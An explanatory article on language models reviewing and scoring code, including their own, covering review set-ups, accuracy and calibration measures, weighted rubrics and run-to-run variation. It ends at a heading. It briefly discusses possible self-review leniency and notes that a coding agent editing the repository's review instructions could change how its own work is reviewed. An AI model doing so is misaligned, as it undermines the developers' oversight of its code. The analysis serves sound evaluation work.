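# Using a language model to review and score its own code: scoring methods, reliability and biases

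## How a language model reviews code and gives it a score

Code review means checking a program, or a change to one, for mistakes before the code goes into use. It became a formal discipline in 1976, when Fagan published a staged inspection procedure at IBM. For most of the time since then, people wrote code and other people reviewed it. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, first changed how code is written. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools to read and edit files, run commands and try again after a failure, can now build a whole application from a description. The same models can read code and comment on it, so people who build software this way often ask the model that wrote a program to check it.

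The author model is the language model that wrote the code, and the reviewer model is the one that judges it. The same model can do both. Researchers call the general practice of judging work with a large language model (LLM) "LLM-as-a-judge". *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identifies 42 studies of this practice in software engineering, the first from 2023. In 27 of them, a model judged generated code.

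Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a web service for booking sports halls. The agent writes about 6,000 lines of code, including log-in, a database, payments and tests, and all the tests pass. In the same conversation, the developer then writes, "Audit this codebase and rate it out of 10." The agent replies with some praise, four suggestions and an 8. How useful that 8 is depends on which files the agent read, what the developer asked for, and how the same agent would score other services, good and bad.

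### One review, step by step

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of language models as judges of code, reduces the procedure to one line:

J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

Here p is the programming task, r is the code that somebody wrote in response (or several versions of it), q is the instruction to judge, and ⊕ joins the three into a single prompt. J is the resulting judgment. He and colleagues add two inputs: the criteria, such as correctness or readability, and an optional reference solution for comparison. In the booking example, p is the developer's original description, r is the 6,000 lines and q is one short sentence. The example has no criteria or reference solution.

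Most reviews start from a set of changes to a program. Developers usually submit these as a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the main code, and the reviewer model receives the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide to setting up reviews with the company's coding agent Codex, shows a complete review prompt. A script inserts the name of the repository (the project's store of files), the names of the changed files, and the diff with five unchanged lines around each change. The model runs in a read-only sandbox, where it can read the rest of the repository but not change it.

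*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its own code reviewer. Reviewing only the diff is fastest, but the diff often doesn't show how the change interacts with code elsewhere. A GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could execute code.

Reviewing an entire repository takes more organisation. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes an open-source system that first divides a repository into components and records where each one accepts outside input and what its users should be able to do. A second task proposes likely kinds of weakness in each component. A third task starts afresh, treats every proposal as unverified, and must support any weakness it confirms with file names, line numbers and a realistic attack. An audit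 of a medium-sized repository takes an hour or two. GitHub's researchers had reported more than 80 vulnerabilities with the system. They split the work because models often skip steps when one large prompt contains them all. The developer of the booking service put all the steps in one large prompt, which doesn't require the agent to open every file.

Much of the outcome depends on the prompt. OpenAI's prompt tells the model that it is reviewing a change "made by another engineer". It asks only for actionable problems that the change introduced, with exact file and line references, and discourages minor remarks. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers who want a score usually put a rubric in the prompt, which describes what the marks mean, along with a numerical scale or a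 yes/no question. "Rate it out of 10" gives a scale but no rubric, so the difference between a 6 and an 8 is left to the model.

The answer can take several forms:

| Form of answer | In the booking example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of findings | "Two users can book the same slot" | How good the code is overall |
| Yes/no verdict | "Not ready to merge" | How far it falls short |
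| Number | "8 out of 10" | What the marks stand for, without a rubric |
| Choice between versions | "Version B is better than version A" | Whether either is good enough |

A single review can combine written findings, numeric scores and a verdict. In OpenAI's format, each finding has a title, an explanation, a file and line range, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence between 0 and 1. The review then gives an overall verdict, either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", and a confidence for that verdict.

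Before a developer sees any of this, many tools drop some of the findings. Trębacz and colleagues give the rule they aim at. A finding is worth showing when the following sum is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented figures, that an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. Reporting a finding with a 50% chance of being right then saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. For a finding with a 10% chance, the result is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the tool should leave it out. OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. It tolerates oversensitivity in the checks that score a model's code during training. A review without comments therefore means only that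 no finding met the tool's threshold, which is a weaker result than a high score.

### Three arrangements of author and reviewer

The booking agent reviewed its code in the same conversation where it had written it, so its input still included the developer's requests, its own reasoning, the compromises it had made and its reports of success. This arrangement is the easiest, since it takes only one more message, and it gives the reviewer the best record of what the developer wanted.

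In a fresh-context review, a new session, possibly of the same model, sees the code but not the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this method with three others: a single review in the original conversation, a second review in that conversation, and a new session that receives the original request together with the code. Song puts a typical working conversation at more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and the finished work at about 5,000. The fresh-context review did better than the repeated review, but its advantage over the single review was not statistically significant once Song had excluded a run with unverifiable records. One drawback of the method is that a reviewer without the developer's request cannot tell whether a booking service lacks a cancellation button by mistake or by agreement.

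Codex works in this second way. According to Trębacz and colleagues, its code generator and reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. They looked for signs that the reviewer was lenient with its own code by comparing how often its comments led the author to change something. This happened with 46% of comments on pull requests that Codex had written entirely and 53% of comments on those that people had written. They consider the two figures similar enough to be reassuring. But the comparison covers only comments that the reviewer made, so it leaves out any bugs the reviewer didn't mention.

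In the third arrangement, a different model reviews the code. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant that can run on models from several companies, includes a critic that deliberately runs on a different model from the one in charge of the session, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. GPT models already criticised work from Claude sessions, and in May 2026 GitHub extended the critic so that a Claude model criticises work from GPT sessions (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's reason is that a contrasting model is less likely to share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. This is plausible, but it is a design argument, not a measurement. Monperrus (2026) wants agents to replace most human reviewers, but concedes in *The End of Code Review* that a model family reviewing its own code may miss the weaknesses it tends to write.

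Users cannot always tell which arrangement they have. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a /code-review command that used to run inside the user's conversation, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. Since version 2.1.218, it runs by default in the background with its own context window, though it still runs in the foreground in some cases, such as when a second review starts before the first has finished.

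### Ten programs and four measures

To measure how well a model reviews code, a tester needs code with reference labels, which are the verdicts the tester treats as correct. For example, a tester might have a reviewer model give each of ten small programs a score out of 10 and approve those that score 7 or more. According to the reference labels, six of the programs are correct and four are faulty.

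| Program | Reference label | Score | Reviewer's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | correct | 9 each | approve | right |
| D, E | correct | 7 each | approve | right |
| F | correct | 5 | reject | false rejection |
| G | faulty | 8 | approve | false acceptance |
| H | faulty | 6 | reject | right |
| I | faulty | 4 | reject | right |
| J | faulty | 3 | reject | right |

A false rejection is correct code that the reviewer turns down, which happens here to one correct program in six, or 17%. A false acceptance is faulty code that the reviewer approves, which happens to one faulty program in four, or 25%. The reviewer is right eight times out of ten, but that total doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes, which have different consequences. Rejecting program F causes an unnecessary rewrite, while approving program G sends faulty code to customers.

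Many studies report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real (three of the reviewer's four rejections), and recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer catches (three of the four faulty programs).

Calibration is how closely a reviewer's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the reviewer gives ten verdicts, each with 90% confidence, and eight turn out right, it is overconfident by ten percentage points. A score such as 8 out of 10 can't be checked for calibration until someone specifies what it predicts, such as an 80% chance that the service runs for a month without a serious bug.

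Discrimination is the ability to give good code higher scores than bad code, regardless of the pass mark. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the share of pairs of one correct and one faulty program in which the correct program scores higher. The ten programs form 24 such pairs, and the correct program scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A reviewer that scored at random would get about 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

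If the reviewer adds one point to every score, the order of the programs and the AUROC stay the same. But program H now reaches the pass mark, and false acceptances double to two in four. A reviewer can be far too generous and still rank code well. Raising the pass mark then corrects much of the error, but it can't correct low discrimination. A single score, such as the 8 for the booking service, isn't enough to measure either generosity or discrimination.

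### Where the reference labels come from

The easiest way to judge a program is to run its tests and label it correct if it passes and faulty if it fails. However, a program that passes may still have faults that nobody thought to test for.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns comments that maintainers, the people responsible for a project, left on old pull requests into tests. For example, a maintainer of a messaging library noticed that a new check would crash on a certain malformed input, so the test feeds the code that input and checks that the code rejects it without crashing. To grade a review tool, the benchmark gives the tool's comments to a separate coding agent, which revises the code accordingly, and then runs the test on the result. Four tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together solved only about 40% of the tasks. This figure measures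 how well the tools raise the issues that maintainers raised. Zhang and colleagues also observed that the tools often commented on other aspects of the code, which these tests do not credit.

The way a tester builds a label can decide whether a review passes. In another case, a maintainer objected that a database field was too short and asked for one without a length limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it or adding a note to the documentation. A language model that compared the two comments counted them as the same concern, but the test required the unlimited field, so Claude Code's review failed.

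In expert adjudication, specialists examine each case and settle on a verdict. Trębacz and colleagues used human evaluators in this way to judge their reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Expert adjudication is slow and expensive, and it works best on comments that already exist, because finding what a reviewer missed would require the experts to search all the code themselves.

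A tester can avoid that search by planting the faults. Song put five errors into each of 30 pieces of work, ten of them Python programs, so all 150 planted errors were known. But when a reviewer finds a genuine error that nobody planted, the scoring counts it as a false alarm. Only 21% to 32% of the findings in Song's four arrangements matched a planted error, and the scoring cannot show how many of the rest were real errors.

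### Review features in current coding agents

By 2026 the main coding agents all came with an automatic reviewer, chiefly because agents had made code faster to write than to read. In March of that year Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year and that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read carefully. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced its automatic reviewer. The same month GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that Copilot did more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. Over 12,000 organisations had it review every pull request automatically.

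The products differ in what they look for and how much they report. Anthropic's hosted service runs several agents on a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, then checks their suspected problems against the behaviour of the code. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. By default, the service looks for bugs that would break a running product and ignores missing tests, so a clean result is not evidence of good test coverage. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* comments only on issues at the two highest priority levels. Cursor's *Bugbot* reviews each update of a pull request and suggests fixes.

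Copilot draws on the whole repository and offers two levels of effort, which GitHub prices at roughly $0.05 to $1 and $0.25 to $5 per review. It takes a project's review instructions from the branch under review, so an agent that edits those instructions along with the code can change how its own work is reviewed.

These companies say their reviewers produce findings, severity levels and verdicts. A model gives a score out of 10, like the one for the booking service, in response to the user's own prompt, without the filters and checking steps the companies have built around their reviewers.

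The companies also disagree about how much authority a reviewer should have. Anthropic's service never approves or blocks a change. Copilot could only advise until September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) then announced that every review would state whether the change is ready, and that administrators could let Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires. That setting is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new commits cancel an approval. GitHub still advises customers to add a human review. But if a project requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, code that an agent wrote can reach the main branch before any person has read it.

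## Dividing a codebase into weighted parts and adding up the score

The agent's score of 8 for the booking service covers log-in, payments, tests and everything else, so the developer can't tell which parts lost the two points. A weighted audit has the reviewer model score each part of the work separately, then calculates the total from those scores by arithmetic. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, gives the usual reason for splitting the score, which is that a single number comes without an explanation and doesn't help anyone locate a fault.

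### From segments to a total

The first step in designing a weighted audit is choosing the segments, and published schemes divide code in quite different ways. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an international standard for software quality and scores short programs on functional suitability, performance, maintainability, readability and reliability. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) scores proposed changes to a repository on four points: which files the change touches, whether it completes the task, whether it does collateral damage such as weakening tests, and how the code should behave when it runs. Neither scheme has a segment for security.

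Segments can also overlap. If a booking form passes user input straight to the database, that one fault may lower the scores for correctness, security and architecture, so the total counts it three times. *The Code of Theseus* (2026), which grades design documents that models recovered from code, limits each dimension to a single property so that a defect lowers only one rating.

Each segment then needs criteria that someone can check by reading the code, such as "every payment request requires a logged-in user". A question like "Is the security good?" is too vague to check this way. Gerek and colleagues have an agent explore the repository before it writes the criteria, so that they refer to functions and types that exist. They also instruct the agent to include only criteria that any correct solution could meet, because a criterion that requires a particular design would penalise good alternatives.

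The scale can be pass or fail, a few steps, or 0 to 10. More steps allow finer distinctions but need a longer rubric. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), a study of coding agents' work on real requests, experts settled on 11 dimensions and described what a 0, a 1 and a 2 look like on each. They revised the descriptions until human raters agreed with one another, and only then gave the descriptions to a judge model. After further revision, the judge matched human levels of agreement on several of the dimensions.

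The last steps are to set the weights, which add up to 1, and to combine the scores. The usual total is the weighted mean:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is a segment's score and w is its weight. Suppose that the developer of the booking service asks for six segments this time:

| Segment | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | 9 | 2.70 |
| Security | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
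| Tests | 0.15 | 8 | 1.20 |
| Architecture | 0.15 | 9 | 1.35 |
| Maintainability | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Documentation | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 7.45 |

The 2 for security might mean that any customer can read other people's bookings by changing a number in the web address. The total is still 7.45, close to the 8 that the agent gave before. Because security has a weight of 0.20, a zero for it can lower the total by at most two points. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a measure of this weakness called failure score retention, the largest share of the marks a piece of work can keep after failing one essential criterion and passing all the others. If correctness and security are the essential segments of the booking audit, its failure score retention is 80%.

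Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe a script for geographic data that GPT-4o wrote using the Shapely library. Syntax errors prevented it from running. It scored 30 out of 100 for functional suitability and 49 for maintainability, but other dimensions raised its overall score to 48.83.

A missing score can distort the total even more than a low one. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build business applications, drops an item from both the points earned and the points available if the judge model is unavailable or its reply is unreadable. Under this rule, if the security review of the booking service failed to run, the total would rise from 7.45 to (7.45 − 0.40) / 0.80, or 8.81. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets, has a safer rule for criteria that don't apply to a task. It moves their weight to the remaining criteria in the same category, so the category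 keeps its full weight.

The weights can also determine which of two codebases scores higher. A second booking service that scores 8 for security and 7 for everything else gets a total of 7.20, a quarter of a point below the first service. If the developer swaps the weights of correctness and security, the first service drops to 6.75 and the second rises to 7.30. Moving just over three percentage points of weight from correctness to security is enough to reverse the order, and few people could defend a security weight of 0.20 against one of 0.24.

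### Minimums, caps and automatic zeros

An extra rule can stop strong segments from making up for a weak one. A hard minimum fails the whole codebase if any segment is below a set score. A cap keeps the numerical total but limits it when something serious is wrong. The two booking services then compare as follows:

| Rule | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 7.45 | 7.20 |
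| Minimum of 5 in every segment | fails | passes with 7.20 |
| Total capped at 4 if any segment is below 5 | 4.00 | 7.20 |

Both rules rank the second service first, whichever of the weights above the developer uses. But they rely heavily on individual scores. If the reviewer is one point too harsh on security, the weighted mean falls by only 0.2, but a segment that deserved a 5 now fails the whole codebase. Minimums therefore suit segments that the reviewer can judge well, or faults that someone can confirm by other means before the rule takes effect.

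*Seed-Coder* (2025) describes how ByteDance used automatic zeros to select training data for a small coding model from a huge collection of GitHub files. A larger model first rated about 222,000 sample files. The prompt listed four criteria (readability, modularity, clarity and reusability) but asked for only one overall rating, which left the weighting to the model. Before considering these criteria, the model had to give a zero to any file that was mostly configuration, was essentially data, had almost no logic, or was generated by another program.

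ByteDance then trained a small model to predict these ratings and removed roughly the worst 10% of files. On 1,178 test files, the model's predictions were off by 0.91 points on average. The average error rose to 1.37 when each possible rating counted equally, however rare it was. The model still had trouble identifying the zeros, so it struggled to apply the rule with the largest effect on a file's score.

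These zeros also reflect how little a file would teach a model about programming, which most audits aren't trying to measure. A web framework may generate files that set up the booking service's database, and ByteDance's prompt gives them zero even though they are proper in a working product. A developer who used the prompt and averaged the results over all files would lower a project's score for following standard practice.

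### Levels that a repository has to unlock

Factory, a company that sells a coding agent, uses gates instead of a weighted mean. Its *Introducing Agent Readiness* (2026) presents a scheme that rates how well a repository supports coding agents, with more than 60 pass/fail criteria in eight groups and five levels. Most criteria are simple checks, such as whether the project has a configuration file for a linter (a program that flags style errors and likely mistakes) or whether its tests can run locally. To unlock a level, a repository has to pass 80% of the criteria at that level and at all the levels before it. Excellent monitoring therefore can't make up for a lack of basic documentation if the two belong to different levels.

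Factory's documentation gives a different rule, under which a repository that passes 80% of the Level 1 criteria has achieved Level 2. A project that passes 90% of the Level 1 criteria and half of the Level 2 criteria is therefore at Level 2 under the documentation's rule but at Level 1 under the announcement's. Comparing levels across projects requires knowing which rule was used.

Within a level, passing some criteria can still make up for failing others. If a level has ten criteria, a repository can fail any two and still pass, and all ten count equally. Factory lists security scanning among the main signals of Level 3, the level it recommends as a target. Unless a separate rule required security scanning, a repository could reach Level 3 without it by passing enough of the other criteria.

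Factory considers it more useful to report how many of a company's active repositories have reached Level 3 than to report an average such as 73.2%. Its dashboard still averages the levels across a company but rounds the result down, so repositories at Levels 3, 2 and 3 give a company score of 2. A repository's level is a poor indicator of the product's quality. Factory places the database CockroachDB at Level 4 and the web framework Express at Level 2, and describes both as successful and widely used. Most of Factory's criteria don't need a model's judgement, although Factory uses a model and had to reduce the variation between runs.

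### Trees of yes/no requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including all the code and experiments, and scores each attempt with a weighted tree of requirements. The root is the requirement that the submission reproduce the paper's main contributions. The branches divide this into smaller and smaller parts, and the leaves are single requirements that a judge marks as pass or fail. A typical leaf requires the code to convert a reward into one of 32 bins as the paper describes. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 leaves across the 20 papers.

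Every item in the tree has a weight relative to the others under the same parent, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. A leaf's share of the final score is its own share multiplied by the shares of all the items above it. In a tree for the booking service, security might carry 20% of the total, log-in half of security, and each of five log-in leaves a fifth of that. Each leaf is worth 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 2% of the total. If the developer adds five more log-in leaves, each of the ten drops to 1%, but security stays at 20%. In a flat checklist with equal weights, the extra items would make security count for more. This matters because trees vary so much in size. One paper's tree has 69 leaves and another's has 1,963.

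In a tree, a high score on one part can still offset a low score on another, because each parent's score is an average of its children's. The tree also treats the leaves as independent, so in the booking example a judge could award marks for a correct password-reset page even if nobody can log in. Later leaves in PaperBench often depend on earlier ones, but the trees don't record which. Starace and colleagues suggest adding these dependencies in future work.

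A model marks each leaf separately. It sees the paper, the neighbouring requirements and the submitted files, or only the ten most relevant files if the submission is too long. Starace and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts on partial reproductions of five papers. They report F1, a figure that combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The judge they chose, a model called o3-mini, achieved 0.83, against 0.49 for random marking. The result differed by type of leaf:

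| What the judge checks | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whether the results match the paper | 0.94 |
| Whether the code ran | 0.82 |
| Whether the source code implements a requirement | 0.72 |

The last row is the closest to ordinary code review, because the judge has only the source code to go on. This type was the hardest for four of the five models tested. All five date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may well do better, but the result is a reason to give a reviewer logs and test results along with the code.

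Each of these trees took several weeks of work with one of the paper's original authors. Later schemes avoid most of that work by having models write the requirements. *CodeWiki* (2025), which grades documentation of large codebases, has models from several families draft a tree from a project's official documentation, and several judges mark the leaves. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a flat list instead. An agent explores the repository and writes yes/no criteria, each with a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). The score is the total weight of the criteria the code satisfies divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

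Gerek and colleagues adopted this design and tested it on 7,291 changes that fifteen coding systems had submitted for bug reports and feature requests in Python projects. Within a task, changes that passed the project's tests usually scored higher than changes that failed (average AUROC 0.826). Writing the criteria for a task costs about 25 cents, and judging a change against them costs about half a cent.

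A change can still get a high weighted score when it fails an essential criterion. With four must-have criteria, four important ones and two that are nice to have, a change that fails one must-have scores 19/22, or 0.86. In one of Gerek and colleagues' cases, a change to the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though it contained a malformed line that stopped the code from loading. They note that a simple syntax check would have caught the error, which is a good reason to require changes to pass such checks before they receive a weighted score.

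### Whether narrow items get better judgements

The best evidence that splitting helps in scoring code comes from Raghavendra and colleagues. They had a small model attempt each of 500 programming tasks 16 times, then compared several methods of picking the best attempt. When a judge gave each attempt one overall score for correctness, the chosen attempts solved 37.1% of the tasks. With weighted criteria, they solved 40.6%. Picking at random solved 22.6%, and picking perfectly would have solved 51.4%. The gain was similar for attempts by a stronger model, from 50.2% to 54.2%.

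Splitting may not explain all of this improvement, because the agent that wrote the criteria had explored the repository, while the judge that gave overall scores saw only the task and the change. In another method in the same test, an agent explored the repository and wrote its own solution, and a judge rated each attempt by its similarity to that solution. This method solved 35.0%, so access to the repository isn't enough by itself. The comparison helps only a little to separate the two causes, because similarity to one solution is a poor measure of correctness and no judge in the experiment both knew the repository and gave a plain overall grade.

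Narrow items seem to produce agreement between judges. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), three models from different companies marked 1,306 items on coding tasks. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of models was between 0.74 and 0.84, where 0 means two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. The researchers credit the design of the items, each of which covers one point and makes sense without the others, but they didn't compare this design with overall grades.

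In one controlled comparison outside code, judges were less accurate when they split an answer into parts. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether reference material supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. Some judges split the answer into separate claims, and others applied one rubric to the whole answer. All four models were more accurate with the single rubric, by 7 to 15 points on one set of questions and 2 to 7 on another. On the first set, the gap came from partly supported answers. Code that meets some of its requirements is a similar case, though nobody has shown that the result applies to code.

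Starace and colleagues also tried grading larger items. They merged everything below the third level of a tree, and the judge gave each merged group of requirements a score between 0 and 1. On one submission this cut the cost to a tenth and hardly changed the total score, but it worked badly in some other cases. They expect fine divisions to become less necessary as judges improve.

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a review system at Meta in which one model lists possible problems in a code change and a second model grades each of them from 0 to 10. An incorrect finding gets 0, a correct but minor one gets 3 to 7, and a major bug or security problem gets 8 to 10. The prompt doesn't define grades 1 and 2. Despite the system's name, the grades measure the findings rather than the code, so averaging them would give worse code a higher score.

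Meta uses the grades, along with hand-written rules, to decide which findings to show. This raised precision from 13% to 78% but lowered recall from 9% to 1.2% on a test set of about 80 changes with problems that other models had found and engineers had confirmed. Like OpenAI, Meta accepted more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms. Each grade covers a single finding, which is about as narrow as an item can be, yet the grading model agreed with developers' approval or disapproval only 62% of the time in a check of 200 reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. The model is older than those in current products, but its accuracy shows that dividing the work into small items isn't enough to make a judge reliable.

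The criteria can also be poor. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at changes that passed the tests but scored low on the weighted criteria, and had another model assess why. The model rated 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because they covered an edge case that the tests missed. It rated the other 46% as redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) finds too few systematic comparisons of overall and divided grading across fields. For code, the evidence that splitting helps locate problems is stronger than the evidence that it makes the total more accurate.

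### Whether the segment scores are separate judgements

If a reviewer model bases all six of its scores for the booking service on one general impression, the audit contains only one judgement. Psychologists call this the halo effect. The weights then make no difference, because a service with an 8 in every segment has a total of 8 under any weights. The risk is greater when the model scores everything in one reply, because it has already written a 9 for correctness by the time it scores security. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges look at one criterion at a time in its main tests and uses whole-rubric judgements only for comparison.

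*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that language models showed a halo effect when marking essays, but usually a smaller one than human raters did. It measured the halo as how strongly the scores for different qualities still moved together after a statistical model had accounted for each essay's overall quality. On one set of essays, the median judge model had a halo of 0.19, while two trained human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On a second set, the median model had 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59.

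Scores that vary separately may still not measure the qualities they are named after. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts, paid online workers and two models each scored summaries for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. The online workers' four scores rose and fell together, as if they had scored one quality four times. The models separated the four qualities about as clearly as the experts did, but their scores were correlated differently. The experts' scores for consistency and fluency tended to rise and fall together, while one model's tended to move in opposite directions. A model's "maintainability" score for code could likewise measure something other than what an experienced engineer means by the word, and the number alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

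In code, one misreading can also affect the scores on several criteria. Gerek and colleagues describe a task in the web framework Django that required a new default for file permissions. Four systems submitted changes that had the same effect and did nothing else. Three changes scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Several criteria depended on the same line of settings, so misreading that line lowered the fourth change's score on all of them.

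A segment can be separate from the others and still barely affect the ranking. Gerek and colleagues' scores on the collateral-damage criteria alone separated passing from failing changes with an AUROC of only 0.583, compared with 0.76 to 0.77 for each of the other three groups of criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues saw the same pattern, because most failing changes did no collateral damage and so scored well on those criteria. If nearly every codebase gets a 9 for documentation, a documentation segment weighted at 10% adds 0.9 to nearly every total and has almost no effect on which codebase wins.

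### Who decides the weights

Gerek and colleagues have a model set the weights, and no person checks them. They hide the weights from the judge so that knowing which criteria matter most can't sway its verdicts. Starace and colleagues set their weights by hand with each paper's authors, based on how important each contribution is, not how hard it is to implement. They concede that many other versions of their trees would be equally valid.

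Weighting every criterion equally is still a choice of weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. The correct answer scores lower than a wrong one that has a heading and a friendly closing, because each minor point counts as much as being right. MBABench-2.0 instead uses very unequal weights, from 0.08% for the file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

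Weighting may nonetheless matter less than people expect once the criteria are good. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. Neither changing the weights nor using a tree consistently improved the results. This fits with the Paris example if most answers are good or bad in many respects at once, because any reasonable weights would then rank them in much the same order. The weights would matter mainly in uneven cases, such as a booking service with five high scores and a 2 for security.

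Weights can be justified by more than intuition. *The Hitchhikers Guide* uses a panel of experts to test them. Each expert states which criteria are essential, and a rank correlation shows whether the criteria with the most support also have the largest weights. A negative correlation means that less essential criteria tend to have larger weights. In the analytic hierarchy process, an older method from decision analysis, people compare two criteria at a time, such as security and documentation, and the weights are calculated from their answers.

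Another reason to give minor items low weights is that judges may agree on them less. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judge models on 2,793 verdicts about research reports and found the least agreement on nice-to-have criteria (a kappa of 0.48, compared with 0.57 and 0.53 for the two more important groups). A long list of minor items can therefore add more disagreement than information to the score.

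The developer of the booking service has no panel of experts, but can recalculate the totals with several sets of weights that seem equally reasonable. If one service scores higher under all of them, the choice of weights hardly matters. The two services in the example swap ranks when the weights shift by three percentage points, so their totals of 7.45 and 7.20 don't show which is better. The 2 for security is more informative than either total, and the developer can check it by trying to open another customer's booking.

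## Whether the same code gets the same score twice

If the developer of the booking service repeats the six-part audit without changing the code, the total may come out at 6.9 or 8.1 instead of 7.45. Test-retest consistency is how closely repeated reviews agree when the code and the prompt stay the same. A higher score after a week of repairs may not show that the code has improved, because two audits of the same version may differ by as much.

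### Why repeated reviews differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model is about to write the score, and the probabilities are 55% for an 8, 35% for a 7 and 10% for a 9. Two reviews that reached this point would give the same score less than half the time. Much of the variation arises earlier, because the score depends on what the model has already written. A review that happens to mention double bookings before giving the score will probably score the code lower than one that doesn't.

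A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output. In practice it often doesn't. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that Anthropic's documentation warns users about this. It also describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and got 80 different replies.

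Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that the main cause is the changing load on the server. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order gives a slightly different result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference is enough to change which one ranks first. When the lab used software whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. A developer who uses a hosted model can't control how many other requests share the batch.

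A model that repeats a task may change only its wording, but it may also change its answer. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the same code per experiment at temperature zero, all correct and differing only in details like variable names and comments. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models on eight tasks ten times, with settings that should have removed all variation. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

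Tools also add variation, because a reviewer that can open files and run commands may take a different route each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents to fix reported problems in software projects, with ten attempts per problem for each set-up. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

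Attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one model, setting the temperature to zero moved the typical point of divergence from the 5th token to the 56th, but the success rate varied as much between runs as before. The model also solved fewer problems at temperature zero, 20.4% compared with 31.4%. Temperature zero is therefore a poor way to make results consistent, at least for some agents. *GYROval* quotes Miller's related warning that a lower temperature may reduce random variation only by adding bias. A reviewer that approves a borderline program in 60% of runs might approve it nearly every time at temperature zero, and the developer would no longer see that the case was borderline.

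Bjarnason and colleagues studied agents that write code, so their percentages don't apply to reviewers, but the mechanism should. A reviewer may open the payment code in one audit of the booking service and spend its time on log-in in the next, so the two scores rest on different evidence.

### Three measures of consistency

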